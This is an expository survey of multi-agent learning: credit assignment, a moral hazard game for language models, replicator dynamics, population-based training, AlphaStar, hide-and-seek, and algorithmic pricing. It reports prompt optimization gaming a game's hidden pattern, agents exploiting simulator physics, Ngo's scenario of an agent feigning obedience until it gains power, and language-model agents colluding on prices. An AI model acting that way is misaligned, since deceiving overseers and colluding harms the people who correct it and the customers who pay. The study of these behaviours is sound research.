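Several research groups do train more than one member of a team, and estimate credit by working out what would have happened otherwise. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used the difference reward on pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. To find the Thinker's credit, they also had the Solver answer alone. The Thinker gets positive credit if the Solver is right only with the Thinker's help, none if the Solver is right either way, and negative credit if the help turns a right answer into a wrong one. Without the Solver there is no answer to score, so the Solver's reward instead combines the pair's result with its result alone.

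In the main experiment, all four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher on MATH-500 with this credit than with a shared reward. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, a Llama model's score rose from 25% to 35%, while a Qwen model's fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also used extra computation to score the Solver's answers on their own, which might account for some of the gain.

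Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent measures the value of having it there, not the value of what it wrote, because the remaining agents see a gap where they would normally see a message. Their method, C3, goes back to the point where the agent wrote its message, substitutes another message the same agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team continue to the end. It repeats this with several messages and compares the scores.

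To check the credits, Chen and colleagues made a reference ranking of alternative messages from many such reruns. C3 with four reruns per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A critic trained on the same attempts reached 0.29. Two independent reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 had little room to do better. In training a two-agent team, C3 beat a method that gives every message the same score by 8.28 points on MATH-500, and it used 37% fewer tokens than a method with a critic.

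When each message got a fixed number of reruns, the noise in C3's credits did not grow with the team. But longer chains of agents have more messages to test. If the trainer can do only eight reruns per problem and the team makes five decisions, each decision gets fewer than two reruns on average, and each message must be compared with at least one alternative.

The method also requires everything that affects the outcome to be in the written record. Agents that only exchange text meet this requirement, but an agent that has changed a live website does not. Zhang proves that when something hidden affects the result, a record of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to show whether an action even helped or harmed. Animal trainers face this problem all the time, since the farmer can't put the sheep and all three dogs back exactly as they were and have one dog turn left instead.

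COSAC estimates credit without running the task or the grader again. It fits a simple model in which each agent's action adds a separate amount to the team's score, then samples how later agents would have responded to a different action. Deshmukh and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the reward a team earns during training and the best possible reward. COSAC's regret was 17% lower than that of the best competing method without a critic on science questions, and 61% lower than that of shared credit on Python programming. Like value decomposition, the simple model is weak when agents' actions matter only in combination, though researchers could add terms for pairs of agents.

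LangMARL uses a language model to assign credit in words. The model reads the record of an attempt and writes feedback for each agent, and other models use the feedback to rewrite that agent's instructions without changing any weights. Separate feedback helped both small and large teams in a game where a row of pistons must move a ball together. With 10 pistons, LangMARL averaged 37.2 points, compared with 33.5 for the best alternative. With 20 pistons, the scores fell to 22.9 and 14.3.

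### Paying to help a partner

Better credit assignment can show that an agent's work helped the team, but the agent may still lose by doing it. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 as moral hazard in teams. If a worker's hidden effort costs the worker 3 and adds 4 to the team's output, it is worthwhile for the team. But a worker who gets half the output receives only 2 for that effort, which is less than it costs, and will prefer to do nothing.

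Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this into a text game for language models. In the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, each of two agents has a list of options with visible scores. One option on each list is unsafe, but the agent can't see which. Its task is to choose the highest-scoring safe option. Before choosing, it can either answer an easy question about its own list and earn 0.35, or lose 0.10 to make a query that reveals the unsafe option on its partner's list. After a query, it can post a warning for the partner. A correct final choice earns 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

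The table assumes that agents pass on what they learn, and that an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option.

| | Partner queries | Partner answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 each | Agent −0.10, partner 0.50 |
| Agent answers its own question | Agent 0.50, partner −0.10 | 0.35 each |

Both agents do best if both query, but an agent that queries alone loses money. Querying is therefore worthwhile only if the agent is more than 90% sure that its partner will query too.

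Malenfant varied the price of a query and recorded how often four leading models paid it. Each figure comes from 45 games.

| Price of a query | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 77% | 56% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 52% | 6% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

When the penalty for querying is 0.30, two agents that both query earn the same as two that both answer their own questions. Sol and Opus stopped querying at around that penalty, and Fable stopped at a much lower one. Muse also stopped querying, but it mostly gave replies that broke the rules of the game instead of answering its own question.

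These models were not trained on the game but were given the payoffs in the prompt, so they responded to the price more like a person reading a contract than a rat learning a reinforcement schedule. In a second experiment, Malenfant paired the agent with a scripted partner that always cooperated and varied the agent's share of the team's reward. At a price of 0.10, querying raises the agent's payoff only if its share is above 45%. Sol never queried when its share was just below the break-even point and always queried when it was just above. Fable answered every question about the payoffs correctly, yet it queried in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. In some of its explanations, the stated reason was to keep its partner from an unsafe choice.

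Larger groups made some models less helpful. Opus queried 90% of the time in a group of two but only 14.7% in a group of ten. Sol queried 96% of the time in a group of ten, but its group succeeded in only 69% of games because one wrong choice made the whole group fail.

### A shortcut that needed no cooperation

Malenfant then tried to improve the models with GEPA, a method in which a model reads records of its own games and their scores, then rewrites the instructions in its prompt. With Muse's weights unchanged, its team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, and queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

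Malenfant had deliberately made the highest-scoring option the unsafe one every time without telling the models, and they found the pattern. Three runs with Muse all produced the same rule, to avoid the top option and take the second. This scores higher than cooperation in the game, because an agent that knows the rule can also answer its own question and so can earn 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00 instead of 0.55.

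Malenfant tested what the new prompts relied on by freezing them and changing how the unsafe option related to the scores. Muse's team success fell from 100% to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on the scores, and to zero when the lowest-scoring option was always the unsafe one. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of the same games, respectively, so the games had not become too hard.

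Three optimized prompts for Opus also reached 100% success. One queried every time and the other two almost never did, a difference the team's score did not show. After the changes, the querying prompt still succeeded every time, and the other two failed just as Muse's had.

Malenfant compares this to blocking, Kamin's finding that animals learn little about a new signal when an old one already predicts the outcome. The comparison holds in one respect, because once the scores on the list predict which option is unsafe, a query adds no useful information and the optimizer has no reason to favour it. But Kamin's rats failed to learn something new about a light, and noticing the light carried no penalty. Muse stopped doing something it already did about half the time, and each query had lowered its score by 0.10 and forfeited the chance to earn 0.35. Anyone maximizing the score would have stopped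 too, with or without blocking. The process also differed, since GEPA rewrites instructions and has nothing like the rat's gradually changing expectation. Malenfant uses blocking as a guide to designing a better training method and makes no claim about how the models work inside.

That method, called CREDIT, builds sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so that no rule based on the visible scores can solve them all. It then replays each game with and without the query, and credits the query only if, in every version, querying improves the result by more than the penalty for it. With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in every game, whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time on the original games but succeeded in only 42%, because it often failed to pass on or use what it learned from the query.

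CREDIT's prompts also kept the models querying when querying was pointless. When the lowest-scoring option was always unsafe, Opus could have chosen correctly without any warning, and replays showed that none of its queries improved the score. Opus had learned to cooperate reliably but not to judge when cooperating was worthwhile.

Malenfant did train the weights of several smaller models, but this training doesn't test for the shortcut because it rewarded them mainly for matching a scripted action and didn't use the team's score. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the team's score might well learn the same rule if they tried the second option often enough, since the rule earns more than cooperation.

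## Is training a population closer to natural selection than to conditioning?

Teams of agents and pairs of opponents usually keep the same members throughout training. Some methods instead train a population and replace its weaker members with copies of the stronger ones. This seems closer to evolution than to conditioning, though the two have much in common and, for one simple learning rule, lead to the same equation.

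Skinner regarded natural selection and operant conditioning as two forms of one process. *Selection by consequences* (1984, first published in 1981) describes three kinds of selection. Natural selection preserves the traits of organisms that reproduce, and operant conditioning preserves actions followed by reinforcers. Cultural selection preserves practices that help the group, even if they don't reward the people who carry them out. Skinner wrote that selection by consequences occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things".

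The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 11* gives Skinner's explanation of why conditioning evolved. Natural selection prepares an animal only for a future that resembles the past. Conditioning partly corrects this by letting a rat learn to press a lever even though none of its ancestors saw one. *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* goes further by treating the science of behaviour as part of evolutionary biology, since both explain the present by a history of selection.

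In words, the analogy is loose enough to fit almost any process of trial and error. The mathematical version is much more precise.

### Cross's learning rule and the replicator equation

In 1973 the economist John G. Cross published a model of learning that changes the probabilities of actions directly. After choosing action i and receiving a payoff r between 0 and 1, the learner makes these changes:

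pᵢ ← pᵢ + r(1 − pᵢ)

pⱼ ← pⱼ − r pⱼ for every other action j

Suppose a learner chooses A and B with a probability of 0.5 each, and A gives a reward of 0.8 while B gives 0.4. If it chooses A, the probability of A rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, to 0.9. If it chooses B, the probability of A falls by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, to 0.3. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected probability of A is 0.6, an increase of 0.1.

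The same averaging gives a general formula. With probability pᵢ the learner chooses action i, and pᵢ rises by rᵢ(1 − pᵢ). With probability pⱼ it chooses some other action j, and pᵢ falls by rⱼpᵢ. Adding these up gives

expected change in pᵢ = pᵢrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σ pⱼrⱼpᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The sum is over all the other actions, and r̄ is the learner's average payoff over all its actions. In the example, r̄ is 0.6, so the result is again 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1.

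Biologists know this formula as the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. In their version, pᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, rᵢ is the fitness of that type, and r̄ is the average fitness. A type's share grows if the type is fitter than average and shrinks if it is less fit.

No member of such a population has to learn from its own rewards. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called imitation of success, in which each member picks another at random and copies its type with a probability equal to the other member's payoff. Suppose half the members are of type A and half of type B, with the same payoffs as before. A quarter of the population are Bs that pick an A, and 80% of them switch, which moves 20% of the population to A. Another quarter are As that pick a B, and 40% of them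 switch, which moves 10% the other way. A's share rises by 0.1, which equals the average change for the single learner.

REINFORCE is closely related to Cross's rule but doesn't follow the replicator equation exactly. It applies a similar update to the preferences that determine the probabilities, so a rare action's probability rises more slowly. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. For the same small step size, the expected rise in the better action's probability is half as large under REINFORCE as under Cross's rule when that probability is 50%, and about one-fiftieth as large when it is 1%. A rare successful action therefore spreads much faster in a population governed by the replicator equation than it does under REINFORCE.

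### What Börgers and Sarin proved

The expected change averages over large random changes, since a single choice in the example moved the probability of A to either 0.9 or 0.3. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, showed when this randomness stops mattering. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states their conditions. Payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, and each player multiplies its updates by a step size that shrinks towards zero. Time is rescaled so that halving the step size doubles the number of rounds in a given period. Over any fixed period, the learners' probabilities then converge to the path given by the replicator equation. When two players learn together, each player's policy corresponds to a separate population, and the fitness of each type depends on the current mix in the other population.

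If the conditions fail, the equation still describes part of what happens. According to the working-paper version by Börgers and Sarin, probability matching then also affects behavior. This is a tendency to choose each action in proportion to how often it is rewarded.

The restriction to a fixed period also matters. Ianni (2002) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice* that with a constant step size and unlimited time, the players in Börgers and Sarin's model always end up repeating a single action, whatever the game. In matching pennies, solutions of the replicator equation circle the equilibrium forever, but these learners each eventually settle on one action. That action can be a bad one, because a Cross learner's policy stops changing once the probability of an action reaches 0 or 1, as *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population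 Games* (2020) notes. A small population can likewise lose its fittest type by chance, and without mutation the type doesn't come back.

Ianni studied a version in which later payoffs affect players' choices less than early ones. Each player has an urn of coloured balls that works much like one of Michie's matchboxes, except that the player only adds balls, in proportion to the payoff, so the same payoff changes the proportions less as the urn fills. Ianni proved that if each player has one action that is best whatever the others do, the players end up close to choosing it every time. Learning is more reliable in this version, but the outcome is no better for the group, because in a prisoner's dilemma that action is defection.

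Later work extended the link to other algorithms, including one form of Q-learning. Its limit is the replicator equation plus an exploration term that pushes all the probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps reintroducing rare types.

### A swarm of bees as one learner

A population can also behave like a learner, as Soma and colleagues showed for a standard model of how honey bees choose a nest. A scout inspects a site, returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance that indicates where the site is. The better the site, the more often the scout repeats the dance. Other bees go to the site indicated by the first dance they happen to see. In the model, they don't compare sites or remember how good earlier ones were.

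Suppose half the scouts have visited a site of quality 0.8 and the other half a site of quality 0.4. The first group dances twice as often, so two-thirds of the dances are for the better site, and in the next round about two-thirds of the scouts go there. The general formula for the change is

pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) / r̄

which gives 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.17 here. This is a variant of the replicator equation that divides by the average quality. Soma and colleagues worked out the matching learning rule for a single agent and named it Maynard-Cross learning. The swarm corresponds to the agent and the shares of scouts to its policy. Each bee corresponds to one sampled action, much like one rollout in a large batch, and in a swarm of N scouts it has the influence of an update with a step size of 1/N.

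The equivalence is exact only for an infinite swarm in which every bee is equally likely to see any dance. To find out how many bees are enough, Soma and colleagues simulated each swarm size 1,000 times, with bees choosing among ten sites with qualities between 0 and 1 and making random errors in their estimates. Swarms of 500 scouts followed the equation closely and settled on the best site, while very small swarms often settled on a worse one. A real swarm of about 10,000 bees uses roughly 200 to 500 scouts. The match is suggestive, but the researchers call their settings largely arbitrary and the result qualitative.

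The swarm in this model is also a very simple learner. It chooses from a fixed list of options in a single situation, and doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward. It can't choose a site that no scout has visited, because that site gets no dances. The result shows that a group can learn by trial and error when its members only imitate, but not that imitation could replace reinforcement learning on harder tasks.

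Animals both learn and evolve. *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2014) models animals that repeatedly play games during their lives. In the model, the probabilities of an animal's actions change within its lifetime according to equations that resemble those for selection with mutation. Across generations, natural selection acts on features of the learning rule, such as how long an animal remembers past payoffs and how much it explores. Engineers have built training methods with the same two levels.

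### Population-based training

Before training a network, engineers choose its hyperparameters, which are settings that the training updates don't change, such as the step size. A bad choice can ruin a run, and the best setting may change during the run. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by training many networks in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters.

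Each network first learns by ordinary gradient updates. After enough steps, the training program compares its performance with the others'. If a network is doing badly, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better one. It then changes the copied hyperparameters at random, for example by raising or lowering the step size a little, and the network resumes learning. Good settings spread through the population, and the surviving network has usually trained with a series of settings.

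A toy problem in the paper shows why copying weights helps. The score is 1.2 − (x² + y²), which is highest when x and y are both 0. Two runs start with x and y at 0.9, but one can improve only x and the other only y. On its own, each run ends with one number at 0 and the other still at 0.9, for a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the second run copies the first run's weights once x has reached 0 and then improves y, it can reach the maximum score of 1.2.

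Jaderberg and colleagues reported faster learning and better final performance on several sets of video games. They also used the method for machine translation, selecting models directly by their BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Selection only requires ranking the models, whereas a gradient update requires a score that can be related to small changes in the weights.

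Population-based training uses selection, but most of the change in the networks still comes from ordinary learning. The networks also don't need to interact. In a population that learns single-player games, each network plays alone, and the others affect it only when the program compares their scores.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind used a population differently for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the version that played anonymously online in 2019 and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

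Many strategies in StarCraft beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent trained only against its current self may keep improving yet forget how to beat its earlier versions, and so cycle through the same strategies. The researchers therefore saved frozen copies of the agents throughout training to use as opponents. Over 44 days this league of players grew to almost 900, though only 12 agents were learning at any time. All 12 started as copies of networks trained to imitate human games.

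Three of the 12 were main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat every other player. They played current main agents and old players, and faced an old player more often if it tended to beat them. A main agent would face an old player that won 40% of their games four times as often as one that won 10%.

Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find weaknesses that the main agents would then learn to fix. A trick that beat the main agents was useful even if it would fail against anyone else. Six league exploiters played against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The researchers periodically reset exploiters to the network that imitated humans, so that the exploiters would look for new tricks.

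The researchers tested these choices in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. They rated agents on the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games.

| Agents in the league | Elo rating of the main agents |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 |

The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against main agents trained without exploiters. Training against old versions mainly helped agents remember how to beat them. An agent trained purely by self-play was rated 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of an agent that also faced old versions. But the self-play agent won only 46% of games on average against the past version that gave it the most trouble, while agents trained with old opponents won about 70%.

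Although the league resembles an ecosystem, each agent in it improved by reinforcement learning, using an actor–critic policy gradient method. Training did not replace weak agents with copies of strong ones, so the league is closer to a group of animals that learn from one another's behaviour than to a species that evolves. Its link to evolution is that each agent had to cope with a varied and changing population.

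The online rating also doesn't show how AlphaStar would cope with people who could study it. Its opponents didn't know who they were playing, and the researchers write that they did not directly measure how easily someone who played it repeatedly could exploit it. The professional player Grzegorz Komincz said at the time that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later improved the search for weaknesses by giving exploiters specific goals.

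### Selection methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently used the link with evolution partly to design algorithms. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) uses the match between Cross's rule and the replicator equation to design a new learning algorithm for several agents. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the analysis to actor–critic learners in games where the players' actions also change the situation they face next.

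Evolutionary theory also offers a way to check a league. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends treating trained policies as types in a population, having them play one another, and analysing the resulting table of payoffs. A pool of policies is evolutionarily stable if no new policy can spread in it. Any newcomer must either do worse against the pool than the pool does against itself, or do equally well against the pool but worse than the pool in games against newcomers. The maintainers of a league want this property, but average reward can't show whether they have achieved it. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, average reward can stay at zero while every player's strategy keeps changing.

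Developers of language models also apply selection to prompts. GEPA, the method that rewrote Muse's instructions in Malenfant's game, keeps a pool of prompts and retains a revised prompt if it scores well.

### Where the evolutionary comparison fails

Gradient updates are directed, whereas mutations occur whether or not they would help. In population-based training, only the hyperparameters change at random. Even GEPA's revisions are directed, because the model writes them after reading what went wrong. The replicator equation doesn't capture this difference, because it describes only how the shares of existing types change. It also treats each type separately. But in a neural network, one weight affects many situations, so rewarding an action in one situation can change what the network does in others.

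Weights are also much easier to copy than anything an animal has learned. A trained dog's puppies have to learn to sit for themselves, but in population-based training a network can receive everything another has learned by copying its weights. Jaderberg and colleagues relate their method to Lamarckian algorithms, named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Copying also let the AlphaStar researchers train agents against exact copies of opponents from weeks earlier, whereas a species can't compete against extinct rivals.

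Unlike natural selection, population-based training has designers who choose the score, and any mistake in that score affects the whole population. The designers can also keep agents that open competition would eliminate. A main exploiter that can beat only one opponent would probably not last long if survival depended on beating the whole league, but it is useful to the designers because that opponent learns from playing against it.

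Evolution need not bring steady improvement, either in nature or in populations of agents, because fitness depends on who else is present. In a standard example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, animals compete for food worth 2 points. Two peaceful "doves" share it and get 1 each. An aggressive "hawk" takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, and each loses 1 point on average because of injuries.

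| Share of hawks | Average payoff of a hawk | Average payoff of a dove | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 (for the first hawk) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.13 |

Hawks spread as long as they do better than doves, and the population settles at half hawks and half doves. By then, the average payoff is half what it was when all the animals were doves. Selection favoured the fitter type at every step, but the population ended up worse off. Agents that learn by Cross's rule with small steps would tend towards the same mixture, so replacing selection with reinforcement would not solve the problem, and the designers would have to change the payoffs.

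For the same reason, an agent's results within a population are a poor measure of its skill. AlphaStar's main exploiters kept learning but did worse as training went on, because the main agents had become harder to beat. To check that the main agents were improving, Vinyals and colleagues also tested them against agents outside the league that followed particular human strategies.

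## How does competition produce behaviour that nobody chose to reward?

When Skinner taught a rat to press a lever, he decided in advance which movements would earn food. A designer who trains agents against one another may decide only what counts as winning. The agents can still learn a long series of skills the designer never thought of, because each side's progress gives the other a new problem to solve.

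### Autocurricula

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitaire version of Go. One player places black stones on the board, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a learner that finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the game into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

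An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as any change in how well a learner's policy does compared with the alternatives. In the simulated button task, researchers wrote the curriculum by starting the agent farther and farther from the button. Self-play doesn't need a hand-written curriculum, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner and so stays at about the right difficulty.

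Changing opponents also lead a learner to explore. A lone learner finds better actions only by sometimes trying ones that look worse. When a learner has an opponent that keeps changing, the action that looks best keeps changing too, so the learner reaches new situations just by doing what seems best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

The challenges can repeat in a cycle, as they did in matching pennies, rather than get harder. AlphaStar's designers kept old opponents to prevent this. But forgetting an old strategy can be harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences of moves known to human experts, then dropped some of them for new variations.

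Cooperation can produce an autocurriculum as well. A village that is overfishing its lake can appoint watchmen to punish offenders, but then it has to make sure the watchmen do their job.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) produced a long chain of this kind in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and no agent received a reward. At every later step, each hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of the seekers' sight and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers got the opposite. The only other scoring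 rule was a 10-point penalty for straying too far from the arena.

| Games played | Team that changed | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Seekers chase, hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
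| About 380 million | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they gripped moved with them.

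No agent got points for touching a box or a ramp. The reward still strengthened these actions in the ordinary way, because hiders inside a good shelter earned a point at every step. The agents learned through PPO, the policy gradient method that failed on the button task. The designers chose the score, but which actions earned it depended on what the other team could do. Hiders gained nothing by locking up the ramps until the seekers had learned to use them.

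Competition also exposed errors in the simulated physics. The seekers exploited them by riding boxes, and some hiders did so by running out of the arena while shielding themselves with boxes. The reward in hide-and-seek matched what the designers wanted, unlike the badly designed reward that led the program to ride its simulated bicycle in circles.

In the standard setup, the agents needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, and 34 hours of computing to reach the stage of locking up the ramps. They still reached it when each update used half as much experience, but never when it used a quarter as much. When the researchers varied the arena less from game to game, fewer stages appeared, and sometimes the hiders only carried boxes around as shields. Baker and colleagues thought this world probably had no seventh stage.

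The agents' reward was a poor guide to what they had learned. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to do it.

### Do the skills carry over?

To find out what the hide-and-seek agents had learned, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared the results with those of agents with no earlier training and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and putting boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall.

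The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games, yet they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused their way of perceiving the world but couldn't separate the skill of building from the rest of the game. By contrast, a rat that has learned to press one lever would have less trouble learning to press another.

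Self-play with language models has produced wider transfer. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against itself in simple games. Training on a poker game with only three cards raised its average score on mathematics tests by about 8 percentage points, although the training included no mathematics.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues replaced the game with a contest over problems. One model both invents short programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The inventor's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a puzzle solved one time in four earns 0.75 and a puzzle always solved earns 0. A puzzle never solved also earns 0. Two Qwen models trained this way improved by more than 10 percentage points on mathematics, but a Llama model gained much less overall.

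Some of these gains may have little to do with competition. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards, and Llama's smaller gain fits that pattern. Hide-and-seek agents had to learn everything from the game, whereas a language model that plays poker has already learned a lot of mathematics and may only be learning to use it more carefully.

### Ngo's forecast

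In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) thought that competition among agents might one day produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. He described agents that earn reward for gathering virtual food in a rich simulated world. To outdo their rivals, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, and form coalitions. The designers would care much more about these abilities than about the food, but the abilities are hard to recognize and reward directly. Ngo therefore expected designers to choose an unimportant reward that leads to intense competition.

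If so, changing the reward would give designers little control over the motives the agents developed. They could penalise bad behaviour, but it isn't clear what counts as bad in a simulation where food is only a number and hoarding it harms nobody. Ngo was concerned that the agents would keep the motive after they left the simulation.

Suppose an agent learns to value resources for their own sake because they were useful throughout a long training period. Its developers then briefly retrain it to run a company without hoarding resources. The agent could lose its old motive, or it could work out that the best way to get resources is to appear obedient until it has more power. Ngo thought the agent was more likely to feign obedience, because that requires only one new inference, while losing the motive requires training to remove a goal that it has rewarded many times.

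Ngo therefore proposed shaping the agents' experience as well as their reward during the long first stage. Humans would give instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that obedience is the only habit that is always rewarded. This would separate obedience from self-interest, much as moving the coin during training could have taught the CoinRun agent to follow the coin instead of always going right. Humans could tell the agents to do things nobody would want in real life, since the aim is to teach obedience in general.

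Readers of the post objected that a program would have to judge whether the agents had obeyed. If the program tells them to jump and rewards the longest time off the ground, they will learn to jump off cliffs. Agents might also obey only because disobedience gets them killed, and stop once they are out of the simulation. An agent could also get food by imitating the humans' voice and ordering others to bring it some, so the agents would learn to distrust any instruction that didn't come in exactly the usual form.

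Another reader used Ngo's argument against the proposal. An agent that already values its survival can learn that following instructions helps it survive, which again requires one inference rather than a new motive. Ngo agreed this was a concern but hoped that timing would help. Instructions could begin perhaps 20% of the way through training, whereas the retraining for the company would begin after 99% of it. Designers can also choose instructions that conflict with the agent's existing motives, but it is much harder to make the work of running a company conflict with them. These measures reduce the problem, but an agent that obeys in order to survive would still pass every test in which disobedience is punished.

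Leading models did go through a long first stage of training, as Ngo thought plausible, but they learned mostly from text and did not have to compete for anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes pretraining on public web pages, other datasets and text written by other models, followed by further training to turn the model into an assistant with the values in Anthropic's constitution. Ngo wrote in 2020 that GPT-3, a language model trained on text, was the existing system closest to the two-stage picture Ngo had in mind.

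The claim about reward has held up better than the claim about competition. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next token, yet the model learns grammar, arithmetic and programming because they improve its predictions. The forecast about motives is harder to assess. A model's training text covers greed and cartels, but the model has never gained anything from them, and the text covers honesty at least as much.

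### Programs that learned to keep prices high

When competing learners set prices, they can reach a result that nobody asked for. Suppose several shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10, and customers buy from the cheapest. A shop charging 14.99 can undercut any shop charging 15, so in a single round the price falls to about 10. If the shops compete repeatedly, they can do better by all charging 15 and punishing any shop that charges less.

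Whether that is worthwhile depends on the number of shops, n, and on the discount factor γ. If all of them keep the price up, each gets 1/n of the total profit every round. A shop that undercuts gets nearly all of it once, then nothing if the others respond by selling at cost for good. Keeping the price up is at least as good when

(1/n) / (1 − γ) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1 − 1/n

A cartel of two shops can last only if each shop values the next round's money at least half as much as this round's. With eight shops, the figure is 87.5%, so a large cartel should be harder to maintain.

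In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple programs would discover such a strategy. Their Q-learning programs sold similar but not identical products. Each program saw the prices from the previous round and received its own profit as reward, and the programs had no way to communicate. They typically earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to the old high price over the next several rounds. The program that cut its price first usually lost money by doing so.

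This looks like tit-for-tat, which most of the independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma failed to find, but here customers bear the cost of the cooperation.

Other economists doubt that the programs had learned to collude. Abada and Lambin argue that high prices can result when programs stop experimenting before they learn that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the result depends on which estimates the program updates. An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. If it also calculates what it would have earned at every other price and updates those estimates too, prices fall close to the competitive level. These later results show that high prices alone are not good evidence that programs learned to punish, but the response to the forced price cut is good evidence that some did.

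Learning was also slow, taking hundreds of thousands of rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 1,300 years to complete 500,000 rounds. One that changed it every minute would need about a year, but its costs and customers would have changed by then.

### Language models that already know how

Language models can skip this learning. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game in which three to eight agents each had a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximize their own profit. The models were not trained during the game, so their weights stayed the same. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

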